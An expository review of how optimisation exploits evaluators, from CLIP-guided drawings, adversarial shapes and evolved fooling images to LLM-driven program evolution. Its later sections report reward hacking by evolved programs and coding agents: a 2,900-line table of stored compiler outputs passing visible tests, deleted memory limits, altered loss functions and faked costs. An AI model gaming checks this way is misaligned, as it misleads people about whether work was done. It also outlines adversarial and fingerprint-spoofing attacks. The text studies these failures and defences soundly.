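Frans and colleagues also tried negative prompts, descriptions the drawing should not match. The program raises the drawing's score for the caption and lowers its score for the negative prompt, which gets three-tenths as much weight as the caption. With "words and text" as a negative prompt, the "Hashtag" drawing had fewer words and gained a set of faces like those on social media. In another drawing, the negative prompt "many sailboats" left only one boat. The researchers selected these examples because they worked. Negative prompts often had little effect, and the researchers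 found none that improved drawings in general.

### Lines and circles in place of free curves

Mathur and colleagues argue that freely shaped curves are needlessly flexible, so their program, CLIPDraw++, draws with straight lines, circles and semicircles. It can move and stretch these shapes, and each has only two to four control points. The shapes start out faint, and the program darkens the useful ones. It also uses dropout. Unlike cropping, which varies the view of the finished picture, dropout leaves out a random selection of shapes at every step, so the score can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

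The method averaged a CLIP score of 0.337, against 0.311 for CLIPDraw, and its sketches look cleaner. The higher CLIP score is weak evidence of fewer exploits, because CLIP also guided the search. BLIP, another image-text model, is a better check, and its scores rose from 0.261 to 0.422.

However, CLIPDraw++ differs in more than its primitives. It uses an image generator to place the first shapes and also rewards resemblance to a picture from that generator. In a closer comparison, Mathur and colleagues put free curves into their own system and kept everything else the same. The curves gave noisier sketches with lower CLIP scores, which suggests that the simpler shapes helped, at least in the examples shown.

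### Transparent shapes that mislead a classifier

The same kind of genome can also serve as a deliberate attack. Williams and Li (2022), in *Art-Attack*, evolved transparent circles, triangles and rectangles on top of CIFAR-10 photographs. The evaluators were three image classifiers, not CLIP, and the search tried to make each network choose a particular wrong label. The program kept one set of shapes, mutated it and accepted the child only if it scored better. The score was

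log(probability of the target label) − log(total probability of all other labels).

After drawing the shapes, the program limited the change in every colour value to 5% of the full range. The altered photographs stayed close to the originals, so the results are adversarial perturbations rather than fooling images. Williams and Li ran 900 attacks on each network, one for each of the nine wrong labels for each of 100 photographs. Each attack used at most 10,000 queries (runs of the classifier). The table gives success rates for the three networks and the range of average queries.

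| Shapes | Success rates | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 58.6%, 54.4%, 58.0% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 5 triangles | 80.9%, 73.0%, 75.9% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 5 rectangles | 82.7%, 74.6%, 77.3% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 triangles | 95.8%, 90.0%, 93.4% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 35 rectangles | 95.8%, 89.4%, 92.4% | 1,199–1,556 |
| 100 circles | 98.1%, 94.3%, 99.0% | 893–1,089 |

Circles did worst in small numbers and best in large numbers, probably because they were small. Williams and Li limited the radius to about five pixels in a 32 × 32 picture but didn't limit the size of the other shapes. At the random start, an average circle covers about 3% of the picture, a triangle 8% and a rectangle 11%. Five circles therefore leave most of the photograph untouched, while a hundred can make many small, separate changes. As more triangles or rectangles are added, they eventually overlap over large areas and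 make the search harder, and beyond a certain number the success rate fell.

Williams and Li conclude that these networks are especially vulnerable to noise in local patches. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the circles' shape from the effect of their small size. A run with equally small triangles would do so.

The shapes also beat GenAttack, an evolutionary attack that searches an 8 × 8 colour grid and smoothly enlarges it to cover the picture. GenAttack sets only 192 numbers, while 100 circles require 700, yet even the worst choice of shapes succeeded more often. With the best settings, Art-Attack needed up to 50% fewer queries than GenAttack and another attack. A smaller genome is therefore not necessarily better for an attacker, because the genome must also produce changes that affect the classifier. Sharp-edged patches apparently did this more effectively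 than smooth blurs.

### Language models that write vector graphics

Scalable Vector Graphics, or SVG, is a text format that lists the shapes in a picture with their positions and colours. Language models can write SVG code, so recent work often trains a model to draw instead of optimising one drawing at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drawings for a caption, a program renders and scores them, and training makes drawings like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, has the same role as fitness in evolution.

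Written words reappeared in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where the model used SVG's text element to print the exact caption on the picture, which raised the CLIP score. The researchers removed such elements before rendering and added a larger image-text model as a judge. Removing text elements blocks the easiest way to write words, but strokes can still form letters, as they did in CLIPDraw, which had no text element.

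"Drawing with LLMs", a 2025 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, also checked for text. Its scoring code combined an aesthetic score with a measure of how well a model could answer questions about the picture. It then multiplied the result by a text-recognition score, so a low value for that score could ruin an otherwise excellent entry. The organisers evidently saw a risk that entrants would write answers into their pictures, though one cannot tell from the code how many tried.

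Penalties for text don't always work either. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a rubric, a list of criteria that an image-text model applied to each drawing. When they made the rubric stricter and dropped its criteria for style, the model increasingly wrote words from the caption into its drawings, despite an explicit penalty. The penalty may have been too small. It had a weight of 2, and the other five criteria may have had weights of 4 or 5, as in the standard rubric. If so, the penalty could lower the reward by at most about 0.1 on a scale up to 1, and adding words would still increase the total reward if it gained more than that on the other criteria.

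The same study shows a very different exploit. Ran and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of CLIP score, aesthetic score and predicted human preference. Its icons filled up with overlapping strokes and repeated decorative lines.

| Measure on icons | Before training | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the standard rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.266 | 0.232 | 0.269 |
| Aesthetic score | 4.42 | 6.21 | 4.87 |
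| Rubric score | 0.395 | 0.262 | 0.683 |
| Average code length (tokens) | 300 | 6,300 | 700 |

The CLIP score fell even though it was part of the reward, so the search exploited the aesthetic model, whose score was easier to raise. Adding evaluators to a reward therefore doesn't help if a gain in one score can make up for a loss in another. The damage was less clear on more detailed illustrations, where the CLIP score fell from 0.244 to 0.196 but the rubric score rose slightly.

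The rubric-trained model scores high on the rubric partly because it was trained on similar criteria. But people also preferred its drawings to the untrained model's in 122 of 150 comparisons, with 14 ties. They did not compare its drawings with those of the model trained on the mixture.

CLIP's scores for these drawings may be unreliable because it was trained mostly on other kinds of picture. Rodriguez and colleagues found that its reward was too weak for abstract drawings made of simple shapes, and that training worked better when they asked an image-text model whether the drawing matched the caption. Ran and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 900 SVG drawings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.55 for CLIP, 0.61 for the aesthetic score and 0.79 for a rubric. *SVG-Score* (2026) trains evaluators on human ratings, including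 versions of CLIP adapted to SVG. But a score that matches human ratings of ordinary drawings may not match them for drawings that a search has optimised, and the 900 drawings came from models that had not been trained against any of these scores.

SVG code also allows exploits that have little to do with what the evaluator has learned. In another experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues rewarded a model for copying a target picture. An SVG file sets its own canvas size, and the scoring program resized the target to match. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which removed nearly all the detail from both pictures and made them almost identical. Rendering every drawing at the target's original size fixed this.

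Their reward for short code caused a different problem. It was

1 − (max(0, L − T/2) / T)²,

where L is the length of the model's code and T the length of the reference code. Any code up to half the reference length earned the full reward, and in some runs the model wrote less and less until its output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues got stable training by giving this reward a low weight at first and increasing it later. Without pressure towards short code, the opposite can happen. *RefineSVG* (2026), which also trains a model to copy pictures, reports that the model tends to pile up redundant shapes that lengthen the code without improving the picture.

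## What do evolved grammars and drawing programs find?

Researchers evolved drawing code long before language models could write it. Their genomes were formulas, grammars and small programs, which can all produce a detailed picture from very few instructions. Formulas evolved against fixed detectors mostly produced patterns that people did not recognise. Programs evolved against critics, which are networks that researchers retrain on each new exploit, produced many images that look like handwritten digits. It is less clear how much the encoding contributed to that success.

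### How formulas, grammars and programs draw

A formula genome is a tree whose leaves are x, y and constants. Every other node applies a function, such as addition or sine, to the values below it. The program evaluates the tree once for each pixel and uses the result as that pixel's brightness. For example, if x and y run from −1 to 1, the formula |sin(10x)| draws six bright vertical stripes.

In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, Machado, Correia and Romero (2012) used mutations that swap or replace whole branches of the tree and others that insert, delete or change a single node. Their effects vary greatly in size. Changing the 10 to a 9 only widens the stripes, but replacing the leaf x with x² + y² turns them into rings. One node in a CPPN can feed several others, but a tree has to repeat a sub-formula wherever it is used, so a mutation in one copy leaves the others unchanged.

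In a grammar, the effect of a mutation depends on how often the program applies the mutated rule. Suppose the only rule replaces a bud with a stem that ends in two new buds, one turned to the left and one to the right. Six rounds of rewriting turn a single bud into a tree with 63 stems. Changing one angle alters every fork, and deleting one bud leaves a single curved line of six stems. Lehman and colleagues point out that shape grammars often suit only one kind of object and take human knowledge to write. If a grammar produces recognisable plants, the person who wrote its rules may therefore deserve some of the credit.

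Fernando and colleagues (2021) evolved a neural visual grammar, which uses neural networks instead of hand-written rules. Tian and Ha describe it as a hierarchical version of a Lindenmayer system, with a model similar to CLIP scoring how well each picture fits a caption. The search compares two genomes at a time and favours the better one. Tian and Ha say that this encoding handles complex spatial relations well, while their own separate triangles suit a more minimalist style. They also suggest that the "painter" (the renderer or generator) determines the style of art made with CLIP, because the same model has guided very different-looking work. The pictures are consistent with this suggestion, but the grammar and triangle systems also used different evaluators and search methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the grammar.

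A program can also contain loops. Vickers, Soderlund and Blair (2017), in *Co-Evolving Line Drawings with Hierarchical Evolution*, evolved programs that steer a pen with commands to move forward, turn, lift, or change its width or shade. Each turn is relative to the pen's current direction, so changing one turn rotates everything the pen draws afterwards. Inside a loop, the same mutation changes every corner. A loop that moves forward and turns 90 degrees draws a square, and changing the angle to 72 degrees makes it a pentagon.

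Vickers and colleagues made one run with loops and one without, both using 290 images of Chinese characters as the real pictures. The run with loops produced highly structured drawings with similar but not identical parts, and the code for one elaborate drawing was only 39 characters long. Drawings made without loops looked more freehand, and their programs tended to be longer because each stroke needed its own code. With only one run of each kind, chance may have contributed to the difference, but it is what one would expect from the encodings.

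### A network trained on one person's taste

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried to automate the choices a person made in Sims's system. They tested five network designs that learned a user's preferences from earlier breeding sessions and then scored new images.

The networks learned little that carried over to new images. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007) report that the best network had an error of 0.2 on images outside its training set, compared with 0.24 for random scores with the right distribution. A search that maximises such a score is unlikely to find pictures the user would like. Machado and colleagues also point out that even a network that matched the user's taste exactly would probably lead the search back to pictures like those the user had already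 bred.

### Formulas evolved against face detectors

Face detectors offered a clearer test, because people can usually tell whether a picture shows a face. In a 2012 study, Machado and colleagues used detectors that scan a picture one small window at a time and test each window in a series of stages. Each stage measures differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles, and a window counts as a face only if it passes every stage.

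A yes-or-no answer would give evolution nothing to climb, so they built a score from the detector's internal results:

fitness = (1 × d₁ + 2 × d₂ + … + n × dₙ) + 10n,

where n is the number of stages the image passed and dᵢ is its largest margin over the threshold at stage i. An image could therefore improve by passing another stage or by passing the same stages more clearly.

The researchers made 30 runs against each of three ready-made detectors, with 50 images per generation for 100 generations. All 90 runs found images that the detector classified as faces, but the researchers judged that only 14 runs found images that looked like faces. Those images resembled masks and cartoon characters, with exaggerated features. One detector seemed harder to fool, since images evolved against the other two did not score highly on it. Using it did not make the results more recognisable, though, as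 five of its 30 runs produced face-like images, compared with five and four for the other detectors.

In *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art*, Correia, Machado and colleagues (2013) extended the method to lips, breasts and leaves, and doubled the population to 100.

| Detector | Runs | Runs that fooled the detector or produced the object | Runs with recognisable images |
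|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Lips | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Breasts | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Leaves | 30 | 30 | 4 |

Overall, 16% of results were recognisable, the same share as in the first study. Correia and colleagues expected their formulas to draw breast-like shapes easily, so they were surprised that most runs with the breast detector found something unrecognisable. Even if an encoding can easily draw an object, search may not find it when the detector also accepts patterns that are easier to reach.

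This would have been hard to predict from the detectors' error rates on ordinary pictures. Correia and colleagues trained the breast and leaf detectors themselves, with 30 stages that could each pass at most half of the non-objects. At that rate, a non-object would pass all 30 stages about once in a billion attempts (0.5³⁰). If every picture contained 1,000 windows, the 10,000 pictures in a run should have produced about 0.01 false alarms. But that calculation assumes ordinary pictures, and selection moved the population towards the rare pictures that pass.

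Correia and colleagues argue that a different fitness formula would not solve the problem, and report that several of the false faces also passed commercial detectors. They suggest, but did not test, training a detector only on clear, iconic examples. Such a detector would miss many real photographs, but images that passed it might be more recognisable.

### Retraining a detector on its mistakes

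In *Improving Face Detection*, Machado, Correia and Romero (2012) used evolved false faces as training data. Their program searched for images that a face detector accepted as faces, added them to the detector's non-face examples and retrained it. They did this 30 times, starting each time from the same original detector, and kept only searches that found at least 300 such images.

On average, retraining cut false alarms from 861 to 643 on 2,166 pictures without frontal faces. On 902 portraits, false alarms fell from 97 to 78, and the number of faces found fell from 852 to 844. The evolved images apparently shared some features with the detector's ordinary mistakes. But other new non-face pictures might also have made the detector stricter, and the researchers did not compare the evolved images with an equal number of them. The program also added the evolved images to the training set without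 a human check. Any that really looked like faces were added as non-faces, which may explain some of the missed faces in the portraits.

These results come from a single round of retraining, with no new search against the improved detectors. The earlier *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* had repeated the cycle of search and retraining 11 times. A network learned to separate 3,322 paintings by well-known artists from images made by formula trees. Evolution then searched for formulas whose images the network classified as paintings. Each round added 2,500 evolved images to the non-painting examples used to train the next network.

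The critics became stricter. The first accepted 18.0% of a separate set of images that people had bred with the same drawing system, and the eleventh accepted 10.1%. Acceptance of paintings by artists outside the training set fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. Evolution still found images that every critic accepted, and the style changed from round to round but did not move steadily towards painting.

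Machado, Romero and Manaris explain this with an imaginary critic that uses only two features. Suppose paintings cluster around the point (4, 3) and formula images around (6, 4). The critic can separate them by accepting everything whose first feature is at most 5.5. This rule ignores the second feature, so it also accepts an image at (0, 10), which resembles neither group. Adding that image to the training set corrects this error but may leave others that evolution can exploit.

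### Small programs against a critic that sees pixels

Soderlund and Blair (2018), in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, used a similar cycle, but their critic was a convolutional network that received raw pixels instead of hand-picked statistics. The genomes were programs in HERCL, a language with single-character instructions for arithmetic, comparisons and jumps. Each program takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness or colour. Because the program can compare values and branch, it can draw sharp edges as well as smooth patterns.

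For handwritten digits, each round worked like this:

1. The critic learned to give values near 0 to 50,000 real digits and values near 1 to generated images. At first, the only generated image was blank.
2. Evolution searched for a program whose image the critic scored below 0.01.
3. The new image joined the generated images, and its code became available for later searches to reuse.

Soderlund and Blair ran each of four versions ten times. Each run lasted 500 rounds and produced one image per round, for a total of 20,000 images. In two versions, the critic trained only on generated images from the ten most recent rounds, while in the other two it trained on all of them. Within each pair, one version reset the critic's weights every round and the other kept them.

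They then had the final critics score the last 200 images from other runs. The table gives the average score as a percentage. A low score means the critic classified the images as real digits.

| Images evolved against critics with | Reset, ten rounds | Kept weights, ten rounds | Kept weights, all rounds | Reset, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, ten rounds | 45.3 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
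| Kept weights, ten rounds | 5.3 | 56.1 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Kept weights, all rounds | 3.4 | 35.1 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Reset, all rounds | 2.0 | 35.3 | 60.0 | 62.4 |

The encoding was the same throughout, so the large differences come from how the critics were trained. Critics trained on examples from all rounds gave average rejection scores of at least 99.3% to images evolved against critics with reset weights and only ten rounds of examples. Those ten-round critics gave an average rejection score of only 2.0% to images evolved against reset critics trained on all rounds. Keeping the weights partly made up for a short training history, apparently because the network still rejected styles it had learned earlier.

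The target during evolution was a score below 1%, but even the most successful images averaged 62.4% with critics of the same kind from other runs. Much of their success therefore depended on the particular critic they had evolved against.

### Did short programs make the digits recognisable?

Soderlund and Blair say many of their images look like digits, and those with the lowest average scores tended to be the most realistic. They contrast this with the unrecognisable digits that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with CPPNs, and suggest the difference might come from their own search's preference for shorter programs. This is plausible, because a short program can easily draw a circle, which can pass for a 0, or a line, which can pass for a 1.

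But Nguyen and colleagues' CPPNs also started out simple, and a lenient viewer might accept their vertical bars as a 1. Nguyen and colleagues also needed an image for each of the ten digits, while Soderlund and Blair's search could pass the critic with any digit. And LeNet divided its confidence among ten digits and could not reject an image, whereas the critic only distinguished real digits from generated ones.

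Soderlund and Blair also attribute much of the change in the images to the critic. Early images were regular circles and lines. Later ones were slightly irregular and looked more natural, presumably because the critic had learned to reject the regular shapes and programs had to become more complicated to pass. If so, the pressure towards short programs started the search with simple shapes, and the critic then pushed it towards more natural ones.

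Retraining does not reliably have this effect. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained an MNIST network on CPPN fooling images, with an extra class for them, and evolution still found unrecognisable images after 15 rounds. The 11 rounds with paintings did not bring the images steadily closer to paintings either. Both experiments had far fewer rounds than Soderlund and Blair's 500, and the painting critic could use only summary statistics, so neither rules out the critic as the main cause. But they make it unlikely that just any retrained critic would have been enough.

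The evidence that the images look like digits is limited. Soderlund and Blair judged them by eye and chose their published examples to show the variety of recognisable images. They did not report what share of the 20,000 images people could recognise. A better test would evolve CPPNs and short programs against both a fixed classifier and a retrained critic, then ask people to identify a random sample of images from each combination. Running the HERCL search without its preference for short programs would test Soderlund and Blair's explanation more directly.

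### The same programs against photographs

Soderlund and Blair also ran their method on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The programs were still short and the critic still learned from earlier images, but the results were much less realistic than the digits. In a typical run, the first 20 or so images were one solid colour. The next 30 or so had horizontal or vertical bands and looked rather like flags.

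The solid colours show that a preference for short programs achieves little when the critic is weak. The first critic's only example of a fake was a blank image, which gave it little basis for rejecting a plain blue one. Later images became more complex and often repeated a pattern at several scales. Some reminded the researchers of a wine glass, a wheel or a landscape. In some runs, evolution stopped after 200,000 evaluations if no image had reached the required level of acceptance by the critic. The best image from these failed attempts was sometimes just a set of diagonal stripes.

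Digits are probably easier because they are simple shapes, and a short program can draw a good 0 but hardly a photograph of a frog. When Soderlund and Blair used only photographs of ships and allowed programs to call subroutines, many of the selected images resembled ships or seascapes, often with a small object on the horizon. Most of these came from a run that also had a stronger critic and twice as many rounds, so it is unclear which change helped most.

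Blair (2019) continued the work in *Adversarial evolution and deep learning*, using 8 to 45 photographs of each of ten landmarks. Some of the evolved pictures repeated one feature many times and left out others. Several pictures for the Golden Gate Bridge had its vertical beams but not its overall shape, and other pictures showed a landmark's surroundings without the building. Blair's explanation is that convolutional networks largely add up evidence from separate features, so plenty of one feature can make up for the absence of another. The repeated buttons in CPPN images of remote controls suggest the same weakness.

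A short program can also draw what looks like random dots, because neighbouring pixels can get unrelated values when the colour changes very quickly with x and y. Blair found such dots in several images, including one for Venice's Grand Canal that at first seems to have no structure.

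## What changes when a language model writes the evolved programs?

Soderlund and Blair evolved small drawing programs by altering their code at random. In the systems that researchers used in 2025 and 2026, a language model reads existing programs and writes a new version, so a single mutation can replace one method with another and still leave a program that runs. The candidates are usually schedulers, mathematical constructions or software agents instead of pictures. Most of the scorers are hand-written simulators, tests and formulas rather than learned evaluators, so most exploits in this work come from gaps in the scoring code.

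### The loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, set the pattern:

1. A person writes a scorer and a simple starting program.
2. The system picks a few good programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new program or edits an existing one.
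4. The scorer runs the result and returns a number.
5. The archive stores the program, and high scorers are more likely to appear in later prompts.

FunSearch prompts the model with two programs, ordered by score, to write the next version. It favours shorter programs as well as higher-scoring ones. It evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needs around a million samples from the model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve files of hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. Several of the studies below used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

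The genotype is still the program's text, but the language model adds a bias toward code that resembles its training data.

### Evolving an answer or a program that makes one

The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and a direct encoding would need a yes-or-no gene for each. FunSearch instead evolves a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

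Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that programs tend to be easier to interpret than bare solutions. On a related problem, they saw in the code that the evolved function treated the coordinates symmetrically, so they searched only for symmetric solutions and improved their result further.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They suggest that searching among programs may help because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the many mediocre ones that trap a direct search may not. Random program genomes have the same bias towards simple outputs.

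However, they mostly used AlphaEvolve's search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The bias towards simplicity now applies to the search method, so the answer it finds need not be simple.

AlphaEvolve also has a generalizer mode, in which one program must solve the problem at every size and the scorer tests it on many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues call this mode harder, but it gave some of their most exciting results. Testing on many sizes should make hard-coded answers less useful, because each new size needs a new answer.

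### Shortcuts that people can read

Exploits in program search are often easy to understand once someone reads the code. Some programs skip most of the work. For example, one task in *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was to spread the parts of a large language model, called experts, evenly across processors. One program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

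Other programs store the answers. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks. One task was to build a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. An agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

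A program can also change what the scorer measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes an AlphaEvolve user whose program created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". In *Progress over Points* (2025), where the evolved code trains a language model, some programs altered the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors.

Mathematical scorers have subtler gaps. Georgiev and colleagues mention scorers that check a condition only at separate points, even though it should hold for the whole function. A function that must never be negative could pass such a check and still be negative between the points.

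People can often fix a hand-written scorer once they understand the shortcut. Cheng and colleagues, for example, added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. But there is no single rule to add that would stop a learned evaluator like AlexNet from labeling red stitching as a baseball.

### An audit of five scorers

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful count so far. It covers 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for every combination of five tasks and three search methods. The researchers reran the leading programs and checked whether they had done the whole task.

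The table shows how many of the checkable runs ended with a faulty program as the winner. The last column gives the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch.

| Task | Fault that the scorer accepted | Runs with a faulty winner | Evolution's score relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
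| Cloudcast (copying data between clouds) | no data sent | 2 of 113 | almost unchanged |
| Cloudcast | false price | 2 of 113 | fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | faulty programs already excluded |
| Circle packing | none | 0 of 120 | unchanged |
| Heilbronn triangles | none | 0 of 120 | unchanged |

Only 2.5% of the scheduling runs ended in an exploit, but researchers report the best program from many runs, so the exploit became the headline result. The exploit also spread within runs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this happens because one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Counting distinct program texts would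 therefore greatly overstate the variety of the search.

The false prices were harder to catch because the plans delivered all the data and running them again gave the same false price. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself had submitted. Oved and colleagues found the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

The scorers for the two geometry tasks already check that an answer is valid, so the audit was unlikely to find invalid winners there. It found none, which shows that such checks work for these tasks, but they may be harder to write for a scheduler.

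The choice of language model may also matter, but the difference between the two models tested could easily be chance. With the second model, all 118 winning schedules that the researchers checked included every transaction. If three exploits fell at random among the 238 winners from both models, all three would come from the first model about 13% of the time.

### Limits on edits

Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only parts of the code. This comparison is a rough test of a constrained encoding, because the search can reach fewer programs if some lines can't change.

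In Prism, which places language models on processors, a rewritten program deleted the variable that set the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the model rewriting the program was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but one of its programs left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

The examples make the mechanism clear, but Cheng and colleagues give no exploit rates to support their claim about frequency. A proper test would run limited edits and full rewrites with the same tasks, model and budget, then check the winning programs for exploits. If 2.5% of runs ended in an exploit under limited edits and 5% under full rewrites, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 runs of each kind.

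Edit limits also work only if the software enforces them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory, and found two exploits under limited edits. OpenEvolve marks the part of the program that may change, but it did not enforce this boundary when the model submitted partial edits, and the standard prompt didn't mention it. Cheng and colleagues' Prism example also came from OpenEvolve, so using partial edits may have protected the memory limit less than they assumed.

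Even a strict boundary can't stop an exploit inside the code that is meant to change. For example, a load balancer has to assign weights, so it can always assign zero. FunSearch's cap set program is safer because its fixed part rejects every illegal point, whatever priorities the evolved function returns. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose this design mainly to focus the model on the difficult part of the problem.

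*Progress over Points* achieves similar protection while letting the model change any line of the program. The scorer restores the correct loss function, data and text length when it runs the program.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend limiting how many lines change at once, to keep a child close to its parent. This may not keep the child's behaviour close, because even a one-line change can remove a safety check. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, and found almost no correlation between differences in code and differences in performance.

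### Search strategies in SpecBench

SpecBench measures exploitation as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. The visible tests check features separately, and the hidden ones combine them. For example, a database may pass separate tests for joining and grouping tables but fail when one query needs both.

Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies. Linear keeps improving its latest program. Autoresearch does the same but remembers the best program so far. AIDE branches out from the program with the highest visible score. None of them removed the gap, and the best choice depended on the coding agent:

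- With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three.
- With Codex, AIDE had the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap.
- With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

Longer searches did not reliably help, and the worst gaps often grew. Overall, the strategy mattered less than the capability of the language model.

Search can make the result worse, as it did in the compiler task. The AIDE run that found the table of stored outputs had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

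The table was also less than half as long as the compiler. Cheng and colleagues suggest penalising long programs to discourage hard-coded answers, but here a penalty would have favoured the exploit. Adding many more tests would lengthen a table but not necessarily a good compiler. More complex visible tests had mixed effects, cutting the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widening it by 25 points on the compiler task.

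Deliberate tricks were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features did not work together or that failed on unusual inputs. These programs count as exploits in the sense that they score well without doing what the tests were meant to measure, but many are unfinished software. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how often a search finds a trick like the stored outputs.

### When a model is the judge

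Some systems use a language model to check programs that a hand-written scorer has already accepted. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a separate agent reads each program's code and excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. The AlphaEvolve team used a model to look for loopholes before a search began. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the model caught common problems, but exploits still appeared often during searches.

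When a model supplies the score, search can exploit what the model has learned, as it does with image classifiers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a MAP-Elites search for prompts drifted towards strange text that fooled its learned scorer. A judge that compared answers was harder to fool.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the judges together with the agents they score. One judge stays fixed for a period while the search tests possible replacements on examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. A replacement takes over only if it does better, and the system then discards the scores that depended on the old judge.

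In Iacob and colleagues' comparison system, which keeps its scoring criteria fixed, an evolved paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. They therefore also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, which resembles Soderlund and Blair's practice of training critics on earlier images. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones, and agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

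Equal acceptance rates do not show that the reviewer is fair, because nobody knows whether the two sets of papers were equally good. The reviewer may simply have learned to recognise machine-written text, much as Nguyen and colleagues' retrained classifier learned what CPPN images look like.

With a similar amount of search, the average acceptance rate from a panel of four model reviewers rose from 21.8% to 38.8% for papers from the co-evolved writers. No human reviewers read the papers, so the papers may have been better or only more persuasive to models. On mathematical proofs, the best co-evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the co-evolved grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the agent's apparent advantage depended on a grader from the same search.

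The coding results are more convincing because they come from hidden tests. An agent evolved with tests and a co-evolved code reviewer passed 82.1% of new tasks, while the comparison system's best agent passed 75.0%.

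## What does search find inside a learned generator or a 3D renderer?

A search can also keep the drawing program fixed and change only its input numbers. With a trained image generator as the program, searches have found synthetic fingerprints that match many people and grainy patterns that CLIP scores higher than real photographs. With a 3D renderer, which draws a digital object from a chosen angle and distance, they have found unusual angles from which classifiers mislabel ordinary vehicles.

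### Fingerprints that match many people

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, introduced latent variable evolution as an attack on fingerprint readers. A phone's sensor covers only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a finger that matches any of them. The attack searches for one image that matches as many people as possible:

1. The researchers train a generator on real prints. It learns to turn 100 random numbers into a partial fingerprint, while a second network learns to tell its output from real prints. This pair is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
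2. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES proposes a batch of vectors, each with 100 numbers.
3. The generator turns each vector into an image.
4. A commercial matching program compares each image with 12 partial prints from every person in a training set. The score is the number of people with at least one match.
5. CMA-ES moves towards the vectors that scored best and proposes a new batch.

Steps 2 to 5 ran for three days for each fingerprint.

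The short vector makes this search practical. CMA-ES keeps a table of which numbers tend to change together in good candidates. For 100 inputs the table has 5,050 distinct entries, but for the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 print it would have 134 million. The generator also gives the search a useful starting point. The matchers look for places where ridges end or fork, and they found none in random static, so if the search began with static, every candidate would probably score zero and there would be no better ones to select. Before any evolution, the generator's images already had ridges and falsely matched other prints twice as often as real prints did.

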